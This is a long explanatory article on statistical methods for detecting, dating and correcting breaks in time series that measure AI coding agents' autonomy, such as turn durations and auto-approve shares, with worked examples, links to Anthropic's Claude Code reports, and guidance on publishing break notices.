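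An analyst who doesn't know the break date can test every date and keep the largest F. The idea comes from the economist Richard Quandt, according to the documentation for EViews, a statistics software package. But each extra date is another chance to find a large F by luck. In a long series with no break, the largest F exceeds 3.8 about 40% of the time.

Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, worked out how large the threshold has to be. The usual theory doesn't apply, because a series without a break has no break date to estimate. These are the 5% thresholds from Andrews's 2003 correction to the paper, for a change in one coefficient:

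| Dates the analyst searches | Threshold for the largest F |
|---|---|
| Only the midpoint | 3.79 |
| The middle 70% of the series | 8.68 |
| The middle 80% | 9.11 |
| The middle 90% | 9.71 |

The F of 7.3 exceeds only the first threshold, so the same data show a break if the analyst chose midyear in advance, but not if the analyst picked it as the best of many dates.

The search leaves out both ends because a few weeks of data give a poor estimate of the level. When the search covers the middle 90% of a one-year series with the same scatter, a shift at midyear must be about 1.7 points to reach the threshold, but a shift four weeks before the end must be about 3.2 points. A search of the middle 70% skips the last eight weeks, although a company usually cares most about recent changes.

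Andrews's thresholds are for long series without a trend, but autonomy series are often short and trend upward. Zhang and Esposito had only 14 batches of scores for their interviewing agent, too few for the thresholds to apply, so they used the largest F to locate the biggest shift without claiming that it was statistically significant.

If the question is only whether the series has a break, tests that average the evidence over all dates have much more power than tests based on the largest F, according to Stata's manual. However, an averaged test doesn't show when the break happened.

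### More than one break

A test for a single break can miss two breaks that cancel out. Suppose the share is 40% for 17 weeks, 43% for the next 17, and 40% again for the last 18, perhaps because a company introduced a fault and later fixed it. The best-fitting date for a single break is the end of the high stretch, but the F statistic there is only about 5 because the weeks before it mix high and low values. Fitting that one break reduces the squared error by about 9%, while fitting both reduces it by about a third.

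Bai and Perron (1998), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, developed tests for the number and dates of breaks. Their model is linear between breaks and changes abruptly at each one. It allows correlated errors, and some coefficients can stay fixed while others change.

Trying every combination of dates would be slow. Two years of weekly data contain 176,851 possible sets of three breaks, but only 5,460 possible segments (stretches of consecutive weeks). Bai and Perron's *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models* (2003) describes an algorithm that calculates the error for each segment and then combines segments into the best overall set. The computation therefore grows only with the square of the series length, however many breaks there are.

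Another approach puts a price on each break and looks for the cheapest description of the series:

total cost = sum of the costs of all segments + β × number of breaks

The method adds a break only if doing so reduces the model's total misfit by more than a penalty, β. A common penalty, known as BIC, is the number of extra parameters times the logarithm of the series length. If the new level and the date each count as one parameter, β for 52 weeks is 2 × ln(52), or about 7.9. The shift from 40% to 41.5% reduces the misfit by 7.3, so the method rejects it. The two opposite breaks reduce it by about 26, which exceeds their combined penalty of 15.8, so the method accepts both.

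Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, introduced PELT, a fast way to find the set of breaks that best balances fit against the number of breaks. At each point in the series, it uses the solutions for earlier points to find the best place for the most recent break, and it permanently drops any candidate date that can no longer be optimal. The running time grows in proportion to the length of the series if the number of breaks does too. The basic version treats values within a segment as independent, though the paper also tests one that allows correlation.

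PELT is guaranteed to find the set of breaks that minimizes its objective function, but those breaks may not come from changes in a product. On almost eight years of hourly wave heights in the North Atlantic, it found 17 changes in variability, while an older approximate method, binary segmentation, found 6. PELT's segments follow the alternation between winter storms and calm summers, so the breaks reflect real changes in the ocean, not in the measuring buoy. A search of an autonomy series could just as easily find breaks caused by holidays.

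### Monitoring a series as it grows

PELT and the break tests look back at a finished series. A company that wants to notice a fault within weeks can use a cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. The chart keeps one running sum for increases and one for decreases:

C⁺(t) = max(0, C⁺(t − 1) + z(t) − k)

C⁻(t) = max(0, C⁻(t − 1) − z(t) − k)

Here z(t) is how far the value for week t is above its normal level, in standard deviations, and k is an allowance that keeps small deviations from adding to the sums. The chart signals when either sum exceeds a threshold h. Common values are k = 0.5 and h = 5.

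Suppose the auto-approve share normally averages 40% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and an unrecorded change raises the average to about 42%.

| Week after the change | Share | z | C⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 41% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 44% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 40% | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 42% | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 43% | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 41% | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 41% | 0.5 | 3.5 |
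| 9 | 43% | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 43% | 1.5 | 5.5 |

The chart signals in week 10, although no single week looked alarming. The last week in which the sum was zero gives a rough date for the change. The estimated new level is the old level plus k standard deviations plus the sum divided by the number of weeks since it was zero, which here is 40 + 1 + 2 × 5.5/10 = 42.1%.

A shift of one standard deviation adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 a week to the sum on average, so the sum takes about ten weeks to reach 5. A shift of two standard deviations adds 1.5 a week and takes about four weeks. Exact calculations in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, give nearly the same answers. The last column is for a simpler chart that signals only when a single value is more than three standard deviations from normal.

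| Shift, in standard deviations | Average weeks to a CUSUM signal | Average weeks with the simpler chart |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 155 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 44 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

If each series produces a false alarm every 465 weeks, or nine years, a company that monitors 20 unrelated series would get one about every 23 weeks.

These figures assume independent values with a known normal level and standard deviation. An estimate of the normal level from only 12 weeks of data is typically off by 0.29 standard deviations. An error of that size cuts the average time to a false alarm from 465 weeks to roughly 110.

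After a release with a known effect, the analyst has to set a new normal level and restart the chart. If both sums start at 2.5 instead of zero, the chart detects a remaining shift of one standard deviation in about 6 weeks on average instead of 10, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 weeks to 430.

### False alarms

Steady growth registers as a break in any method that assumes a constant level. Suppose the share rises by 0.2 points a week, a tenth of a standard deviation. Even without noise, the CUSUM signals a break in week 15. Over a year, the penalized search would divide the same straight line into three steps and report breaks around weeks 17 and 35.

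Fitting a straight line within each segment works only if growth is linear. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise* (2020) shows that standard methods find far too many breaks in a series whose level drifts, and proposes a model that allows for both drift and autocorrelation. However, this model can fit a slow rollout as drift instead of detecting a break.

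Autocorrelation makes estimates of known breaks less certain, and it also creates false breaks. Suppose one unusual week is three standard deviations above normal. If the weeks are independent, it adds 2.5 to the CUSUM, which then tends to shrink. If 70% of each week's deviation carries over to the next, the next two weeks are 2.1 and 1.5 standard deviations above normal. The CUSUM rises from 2.5 to 4.1 to 5.1, and the chart signals in the third week although nothing lasting has changed.

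*Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints* (2021) describes two ways to handle autocorrelation when searching for breaks. The analyst can include it in the model or remove it first, for example by testing the errors of one-week-ahead forecasts. Both require an estimate of the autocorrelation, and an undetected break makes that estimate too high, because the weeks after the break all deviate in the same direction.

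A series with breaks can look much like one without breaks in which random disturbances fade very slowly, as *Changepoint Detection* (2021) notes in its study of the long temperature record for central England. The study favors breaks for that record, but says the final choice should also draw on knowledge of how people recorded the data.

Researchers who study ozone trends are stricter. *Guidance note on best statistical practices for TOAR analyses* (2023) recommends removing seasonal patterns first, checking that a break doesn't come from inconsistent data, and expecting no more than one meaningful change of trend per decade. Anthropic's published series is too short to remove seasonal patterns from.

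### Percentiles and rolling averages

The February chart is a poor input for these tests. It shows the 99.9th percentile, and even in a product with 100,000 turns a day, only about 100 turns are longer than that. If the tail of turn durations is as steep as in Jellyfish's data, chance alone gives the daily percentile a standard deviation of about 5%. One customer who runs 50 very long jobs in a night could raise that day's figure from 45 minutes to about 66. The scatter also shrinks as the product grows, so a threshold based on last year's standard deviation is wrong this year.

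The 99th percentile is based on ten times as many turns, which reduces chance variation to under 2%. It is better for detecting most faults, but it could miss a break that affects only the longest turns.

The other difficulty is that a seven-day average can make a CUSUM chart signal a break after a single unusual day. Suppose one day is four standard deviations above normal. In the raw data, it adds 3.5 to a daily CUSUM, which isn't enough for a signal. In a seven-day average, the same day raises seven consecutive values by a seventh of its size. Averages vary less than single days, so each of those values is about 1.5 of the average's own standard deviations above normal. Each adds about 1 to the sum, and the chart signals on the fifth day.

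Smoothing turns a step into a ramp, so an analyst who has only a published chart may also date a real break several days late.

### A date is not a cause

When a test dates a break, a release near that date is little evidence of the cause if releases are frequent. Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code lists ten releases between 10 and 18 April 2026, and every day in that span is within a day of a release. A random date in the span would therefore match a release just as well as the true date of a break. With one release a month, a random date would fall within a day of it only about 10% of the time, so a match would be some evidence.

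Reading the release notes closely doesn't settle the matter either, because several changes that week could have affected the longest turns. The last column is an inference from the notes.

| Date | Change in Claude Code | Likely effect on the longest turns |
|---|---|---|
| 13 April | It abandons a model response after five minutes without data and retries | Shorter |
| 15 April | MCP tool calls no longer hang forever when the connection drops | Shorter |
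| 15 April | A new cap limits some retries when the model is overloaded | Shorter, with more failures |
| 16 April | Anthropic removes that cap | Longer |
| 17 April | Stalled subagents fail after ten minutes instead of hanging | Shorter |

On 16 April Anthropic also opened auto mode to Max subscribers who used Opus 4.7. That could lengthen turns by removing prompts, but only for those subscribers.

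The estimated date of a break can easily be several weeks off if the shift is about as large as the ordinary weekly scatter. In the spring of 2026, several weeks of Claude Code's history included dozens of possible causes of the shift.

Even the company that makes the product can struggle to find these breaks. Anthropic began investigating user complaints about Claude Code in early March that spring, but at first the complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems. The three product changes behind the complaints had affected different sets of users on different schedules, so together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce the bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find its cause.

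The interviewing agent is a similar case with far fewer releases. The largest shift in its scores came around 1 June, seven weeks after the most recent update to the live agent. Zhang and Esposito could not tell whether that update had taken weeks to show its full effect, an unlogged change had gone live, or the agent was interviewing different people. The underlying model's supplier could also have changed it without renaming it.

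### Comparing client versions

A more informative check is to plot the measure against calendar date separately for each client version. Suppose the measure is permission prompts per 100 actions, and a new version arrives in week 2 and handles 30%, 60% and 90% of actions in the following weeks. The table shows what happens if the new version produces fewer prompts, or if the company instead changes a rule on its servers in week 3.

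| Prompts per 100 actions | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Client change:** old version | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| New version | – | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| All users | 20 | 18.5 | 17 | 15.5 |
| **Server change:** old version | 20 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| New version | – | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| All users | 20 | 20 | 15 | 15 |

Splitting the series by client version can help show whether a client or server change caused a break. If the client caused it, each version keeps its own level and the total moves only as people update. If the server caused it, every version moves in the same week. Splitting by other variables can narrow the cause further.

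| Where the step appears | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| In one version, whenever people install it | The client |
| In all versions at once, for one model only | The model, or the way the company runs it |
| In all versions at once, on one subscription plan only | A price, limit or default for that plan |
| In all versions at once, for everyone | The server, a shared counting rule, or an outside event such as a holiday |
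| On one date, but only in recent versions | A setting that the company turned on remotely and older clients don't support |

Remote settings can also reach users gradually within a single version. In April, for example, Anthropic was rolling out a PowerShell tool for Windows to some users at a time, and people could turn it on or off themselves. A plot by version would show a ramp, so the analyst would also need to know who had the tool.

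People who update early differ from those who update late, so a release that doesn't affect how often users see prompts can still appear to. Suppose early updaters account for 40% of actions and see 10 prompts per 100 actions, while everyone else sees 25. The overall rate is 19, and it stays there when the early updaters all install a new version in its first week. But the new version's rate starts at 10 and the old version's jumps to 25, so the update appears to have removed more than half of all prompts. Once half of the other users' actions are also on the new version, its rate rises to about 16, which looks like a second change.

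Analysts can correct for this by following the same people across their own update. The keen users saw 10 prompts before it and 10 after it, so the client had no effect on them. Analysts can also line up all users by update date instead of calendar date. A client change then appears as a step on the update day, while a server change is spread out because it reached people at different times relative to their updates. This can still mislead if people update for a reason that also affects their usage, such as starting a big project.

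### Checking the model from outside

If measured autonomy shifts in all product versions at once, a change in the model is one possible cause. Several research groups have recently built tools that test whether the model behind an endpoint (the address to which programs send requests) has changed without notice.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to the most likely first words or word fragments of its reply. Almost any change to a model's weights shifts these probabilities slightly. They also fluctuate when the model hasn't changed, for example because of other requests the server is handling, so the researchers compared averages over adjacent 24-hour windows. They reported a change only when the difference was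 large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level.

They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with publicly available weights, which users might expect to stay fixed. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a specific change, although one said it makes changes regularly. The strict threshold makes false alarms unlikely but presumably misses small changes. Monitoring an endpoint with GPT-4.1's prices costs an estimated 14 cents a year, but the method works only where the provider reveals the probabilities. About 23% of reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, did so.

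*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) detects model changes from the model's replies alone. It looks for prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two first words, then watches the replies to those prompts, because even a tiny change to the model can alter which word it produces.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends 800 short requests per check and compares the replies with an earlier baseline. Like a CUSUM, it accumulates evidence over successive checks. In tests with deliberate changes, such as a new model version or a compressed copy of the same model, it detected all but one at the next check. The exception was a small cut in the temperature setting, which controls how random the replies are, and it took 18 checks to detect.

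When the system flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. The model had presumably stayed the same, and such a switch might have no visible effect on an agent's turns. At another provider, DeepInfra, nearly every check in November raised an alarm, so an alarm there would not have helped explain a break on a particular day.

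These tools detect changes in a model's replies but can't determine whether those changes altered an autonomy series. *You've Changed* (2025), which describes another such detector, makes the same point about applications in general, but notes that developers can use a detected change to decide where to look first. If a detector finds no change, the model is a less likely cause of a break.

Neither result covers the rest of the product. The three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 did not affect the API, so a detector that sent its prompts there would have missed them. An analyst could cover the client and its settings too by running the same coding tasks through the complete agent every day and recording the turns and prompts. If turns on these tasks get longer on the day the public series jumps, the product has probably changed. If they stay the same, the cause is more likely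 to be users, their tasks or the way the company counts. This costs more than sending a single-letter prompt. Chauvin and colleagues mention a public project that ran a standard test on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

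## Joining, splitting and publishing the series

Once an analyst has measured a break, the company must decide what to publish. It can link the two parts of the series by adjusting one to the scale of the other. It can backcast, which Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, describes as forecasting backward in time. It can also publish the old and new series together for a while, or end the old series and start a new one. The best choice depends on what caused the break and, if the product changed, on what the reader wants to know.

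| Cause of the break | Reader's question | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| New counting rule or repaired fault, and the company still has the records | Any | A backcast recomputed from the records |
| The same, but the records are gone and the gap was steady during an overlap | Any | A linked series |
| The same, but the gap is unsteady or the overlap too short to judge | Any | Both series until the gap is clear |
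| New default or other product change | How much do agents do without a person's approval? | The unadjusted series |
| New default or other product change | How much do users choose to delegate? | An adjusted series beside the unadjusted one |
| A change that leaves the old measure with little meaning | Any | A new series |

The last row would apply to the approval rate after a new default removes most permission prompts, because the rate then describes only the minority of users who still see them. The OECD's *Data and Metadata Presentation and Reporting Handbook* (2005), a draft guide for statistical agencies, says a complete break can be better than continuing a series based on outdated concepts.

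### Three links

Suppose the old measure reads a during an overlap and the new one reads b. An analyst can convert an earlier value x to the new scale in three common ways:

additive: y = x + (b − a)

ratio: y = x × b/a

log-odds: ln(y/(1 − y)) = ln(x/(1 − x)) + ln(b/(1 − b)) − ln(a/(1 − a))

Suppose the auto-approve share is 40% on the old measure and 50% on the new one.

| Link | Old value of 20% becomes | Old value of 85% becomes |
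|---|---|---|
| Additive | 30% | 95% |
| Ratio | 25% | 106% |
| Log-odds | 27% | 89% |

For an old share of 85%, the ratio link gives an impossible 106%, and the additive link would exceed 100% for any old share above 90%. The log-odds link always stays between 0% and 100%. In the overlap, the odds of auto-approval are 2 to 3 (40%) on the old measure and 1 to 1 (50%) on the new one, so this link multiplies the old odds by 1.5. An old share of 85% has odds of 17 to 3, which become 25.5 to 3, or 89%.

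Applying the ratio link to both parts of the total and then rescaling them to add up to 100% gives the same answer. The auto-approved 85% becomes 106.25%, and the other 15% becomes 12.5%, because that part fell from 60% to 50% in the overlap. Together they make 118.75%, and 106.25 is 89% of that. This also works for three or more categories, such as manual, auto and bypass mode. Without rescaling, the linked categories usually wouldn't add up to 100%.

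A possible result can still be wrong. The right link depends on what the old measure did to the data, and each of these faults would produce the same 40% and 50%:

| Fault in the old measure | Correct link | Highest share it could report |
|---|---|---|
| It counted one group of auto-approved sessions, always 10% of all sessions, as manual | Additive | 90% |
| It labeled a fifth of all auto-approved sessions as manual | Ratio | 80% |
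| It lost a third of all auto-approved sessions | Log-odds | 100% |

If the old measure ever read 85%, the second fault can't be the explanation, since that measure could never have read above 80%.

Sometimes all three links are wrong. In the earlier example of two classifiers, the old one gives 52% and the new one 59% on the same sessions. When the old classifier gives 31%, the new one would give 32%, but links based on the first pair of values predict 38% (additive), 35% (ratio) and 37% (log-odds). The true relationship is a straight line, which can't be determined from one pair of values. An analyst could estimate it by running both classifiers on groups with very different shares, such as new and experienced users, provided each classifier's error rates are the same in both groups.

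Compilers of air pollution records face similar choices when they can't apply a new method to early years. Goodwin (2013), in *Time series consistency*, recommends comparing the methods over several years and averaging the yearly ratios, because dividing one total by the other would give more weight to high-emission years. Compilers should not link the two methods this way if their trends are inconsistent during the overlap. Goodwin also advises trying more than one technique before choosing. If the results for an autonomy series differ by several points, the company should report that range.

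### Why a percentile can't be linked alone

If a company stops counting very short turns, and those made up half of all turns, the longest 0.1% of the remaining turns are the same turns that were the longest 0.05% before. The new 99.9th percentile therefore equals the old 99.95th.

| Minutes | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| Old 99.9th percentile | 45 | 45 |
| Old 99.95th percentile, which is the new 99.9th | 52 | 70 |

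An overlap in July would give a ratio of 70 to 45, or 1.56. Applying that ratio to June gives 70 minutes, but the correct value is 52. The analyst could not have detected this error from the published figure, which was the same in both months.

The analyst needs the distribution of turn durations, which doesn't require keeping anyone's conversations. About 230 daily counts, one for each duration band, would cover one second to 24 hours if each band were 5% wider than the last. From these counts, the company could closely estimate any percentile after dropping short turns. If a new definition joins or splits turns, as with background subagents, the company would need the start and end times of each piece of work.

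### How far back to go

The OECD recommends revising old values as far back as data and resources permit, ideally two or three years. Recomputing them from detailed records is the most faithful method but takes a lot of work. Using a conversion factor from an overlap takes less work, but the OECD warns that the factor strictly applies only to the overlap period, and that it is hard to know how far back it remains accurate.

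Suppose a query has been missing sessions in a desktop app that came out a year ago. Today the old query gives an auto-approve share of 40%, and the repaired one gives 50%. Just before the app's release, the old query gave 30%, which was correct because there were no desktop sessions to miss. An additive link would add today's 10-point gap to that value, raising it to 40% and showing growth of 10 points over the year instead of the true 20.

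*A Mixed Splicing Procedure for Economic Time Series* proposes avoiding this by splitting the correction between the old series' level and its growth rate, according to how long the cause of the gap has probably existed. In the desktop app example, the whole correction belongs to the growth rate. It would grow from zero a year ago to 10 points today, in line with the app's share of sessions if the company knows that share.

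Categories that mix different things are also hard to backcast. *Producing historical time series for STS-statistics in NACE Rev.2* (2009), from Statistics Netherlands, concludes that fairly simple methods can approximate past business statistics reasonably well under a new classification, but that mixed categories make the approximations worse. A company would have the same problem if it split its auto-approve share into auto mode and bypass mode. Suppose auto mode accounts for 15 of the 40 percentage points in July. Applying that proportion to January's 30% share would put 11% of all sessions in auto mode, two months before Anthropic released it.

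A break can also change the seasonal pattern, as happened when Sweden redesigned its labor force survey between December 1992 and January 1993. *Linking a system of time series* (Wallgren and Wallgren) describes how the results for 1987 to 1992 were recalculated. Adding the same constant to every month would have corrected the level but kept the old seasonal pattern.

The UN Statistics Division's *Handbook on Backcasting* (2018) warns that overly mechanical backcasting can make people lose confidence in the whole dataset if it alters past economic cycles without new data or an economic explanation. But if the official series is too short, researchers may backcast it themselves and produce several competing versions. The IMF likewise advises compilers of quarterly accounts not to leave adjustments to users. An AI company has an even stronger reason to do the work itself, since outsiders usually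 have neither its session records nor a full list of its changes.

### Errors from several links

Every link has some error, and a series with many breaks collects the errors of all its links. If k links have independent errors with the same standard error, the standard error of a comparison across all of them is

total standard error = √k × standard error of one link

Six links with a standard error of 1.5 points each have a combined standard error of 3.7 points if their errors are independent. The 95% margin is about 7 points, so an analyst couldn't tell a real rise of 5 points across the six breaks from no change. The errors could instead share a cause, such as reviewers who are too lenient every time. If all six links were 1.5 points too high, the total error would be 9 points. Comparisons of two dates with no break between them aren't affected, because an additive link shifts both values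 equally.

For classifier changes, the company can avoid the long chain by keeping a sample of early sessions and running each new classifier on it. This connects the newest classifier to the first with a single link, so the standard error stays near 1.5 points. But the early sessions will become less typical over time, and the gap between the classifiers may be different on recent sessions.

It can be better not to correct a small break. The OECD notes that agencies often make changes with no appreciable effect on a series. If a change moved the share by half a point, ignoring it leaves a half-point error, but a link with a standard error of 1.5 points would typically add more error than it removes. The company should still list the change, because six ignored half-point breaks in the same direction add up to 3 points.

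A company may have to revise a link as more data arrive. The OECD handbook recommends archiving every published version of the data. Readers can then check whether a reported rise in autonomy came from new behavior or from a revised link.

### Publishing two series

European statistical offices are moving to a new version of NACE, a classification of economic activities. Eurostat plans to publish parallel data sets for many subjects, and countries will report some statistics under both versions for a time. A 2024 European Commission regulation calls for coding under both versions for at least 2025. A company that redefines a turn could similarly publish turn durations under both definitions for a year. Readers would then have time to adapt and could see whether the gap between the two changes with the seasons.

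Publishing two versions of the series can reveal confidential data, a risk that Eurostat's backcasting manual also covers. Suppose the old definition includes 12 business customers with 12,000 sessions, half of them auto-approved. The new definition excludes one customer, leaving 10,000 sessions, 45% of them auto-approved. Anyone can subtract one version from the other and find that the missing customer had 2,000 sessions and auto-approved 75% of them. The company should combine small groups before it publishes both versions.

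The unadjusted and adjusted series should both continue after a change of default because they measure different things. Suppose a new default raises the share of sessions without human approval from 40% to 82%, and the share reaches 86% three months later. The unadjusted series records these shares, and the adjusted series estimates what the share would have been under the old default.

| Share of sessions | Before | Just after | Three months later |
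|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 40% | 82% | 86% |
| Adjusted with an additive link | 40% | 40% | 44% |
| Adjusted with a log-odds link | 40% | 40% | 47% |
| Adjusted on the assumption that the default converts 70% of manual sessions | 40% | 40% | 53% |

The additive adjustment removes most of a real rise in unsupervised action. Out of every 1,000 sessions, 460 more now run without a person approving each action, but the adjusted series shows an increase of only 40.

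Even for someone studying trust, the adjusted series is less reliable than it looks, because the estimated growth since the change ranges from 4 to 13 points depending on the link. The last row is probably the most realistic of the three because it follows how a default works, but it still assumes that new users are as likely to keep the default as existing users were. Publishing the unadjusted values and the formula lets readers try other assumptions.

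A backcast under the new default is even easier to misread. If the default converts 70% of manual sessions, a past share of 30% becomes 79%. The 79% is an estimate of what would have happened under a default that didn't exist yet, when in fact a person was still approving actions in 70% of sessions in that period. A backcast that corrects a counting error, by contrast, estimates what did happen. The company should therefore label the 79% as hypothetical and never replace the 30% with it.

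### A break notice

The OECD says agencies should warn users well in advance of a significant break they can't avoid, and notes that many publish a discussion paper months before the change. Tables should mark the break clearly, and graphs should not join the points on either side of it. Its handbook also lists details from Eurostat guidelines that agencies should publish, including the cause of the break, the exact difference in concepts and methods, and, where possible, a measure of the effect.

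New Zealand's government guidance on data.govt.nz adds that agencies should, if possible, explain how a substantial revision affects commentary they have already published. This would be useful for autonomy figures because readers may remember a claim such as "users trust the agent more each month" after they have forgotten the chart.

Here is what a notice might look like for an invented coding agent:

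| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Series | Weekly share of interactive sessions in which no person approves each action |
| Date | 7 September 2026, announced 10 August. Some users switched later through a prompt, so the effect took until about 5 October to reach full size |
| Cause | New sessions start in a mode where a classifier reviews actions. The counting rule did not change |
| Groups affected | Individual and Team users with no saved mode, and others who accepted the prompt. Enterprise users and scripts keep their old default |
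| Estimated size | 42 points on the affected plans, from 40% to 82%. These plans run 80% of sessions, so the overall share rose by about 34 points |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval of 38 to 46 points on the affected plans. The estimate is too low if publicity led people in the comparison group to switch |
| Method | Random holdback group of 1,000 users compared with 1,000 users on the new default, using each user's first session in the week of 5 October |
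| Other changes | A new model on 9 September reached both groups, so the estimate should not include its effect |
| Published series | Unadjusted share, share in each mode, and an adjusted share with its formula. Past values are unchanged |
| Earlier commentary | Our July report linked a rising share to growing trust. The September jump is not further evidence of that |
| Next revision | January 2027, after the holdback group ends |

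Without the entry on groups affected, a reader comparing plans might conclude that Enterprise users had become much more cautious than everyone else.

### How Anthropic's figures compare

Anthropic's February study includes much of the information required by the notice. It defines a turn, specifies that the duration chart covers all interactive Claude Code use, and identifies the percentile and the seven-day average. It also gives the smoothing method and bandwidth for the auto-approve curve.

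The study is less informative about breaks because it discusses model releases, faster output and product improvements only in general, without listing product changes by date or estimating the effect of any one of them. The captions of the auto-approve and interruption charts describe confidence intervals, but the caption of the turn-duration chart doesn't mention any, so readers can't tell from that chart how much of the movement in the longest turns is due to chance.

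The August announcement about auto mode is almost the reverse. Anthropic gave the date, the cause, and the plans and users affected, though one sentence omits the Ultra plan, which the title includes. Anthropic did not estimate how much the change would move the auto-approve share or mention that it would affect comparisons with the February curve. Users got a week's notice, which is enough time to change a setting but short for an analyst who wants to collect a baseline.

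| Item in the notice | February turn-duration chart | August auto mode announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Dated changes | No list | Yes |
| Cause | Several possible causes | Yes |
| Groups affected | All interactive users | Yes, by plan and saved setting |
| Size of the break | No estimate | No estimate |
| Effect on earlier figures | Not applicable, as this was the first report | Not discussed |

The approval rates of 93% and 97% are given without a sample or period. In the post with the 93% figure, Anthropic does give sample sizes for its classifier tests, such as 10,000 actions by its own employees. Stating the sample and period would take one sentence for each rate.

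The June report on expertise describes its data more fully. Anthropic says the sessions came from roughly 235,000 people, and compares its classifiers' labels with automatically recorded data. For example, more than 90% of the sessions labeled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. But the report doesn't continue the turn-duration series, and it gives only one average number of actions per prompt for October to April.

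Anthropic could still connect the two reports, because both cover October 2025 to January 2026. Publishing monthly turn durations and actions per prompt for those four months would show whether the two measures rose together. The June analysis also records each session's model family, so Anthropic could probably split the actions-per-prompt series by model without collecting new data.
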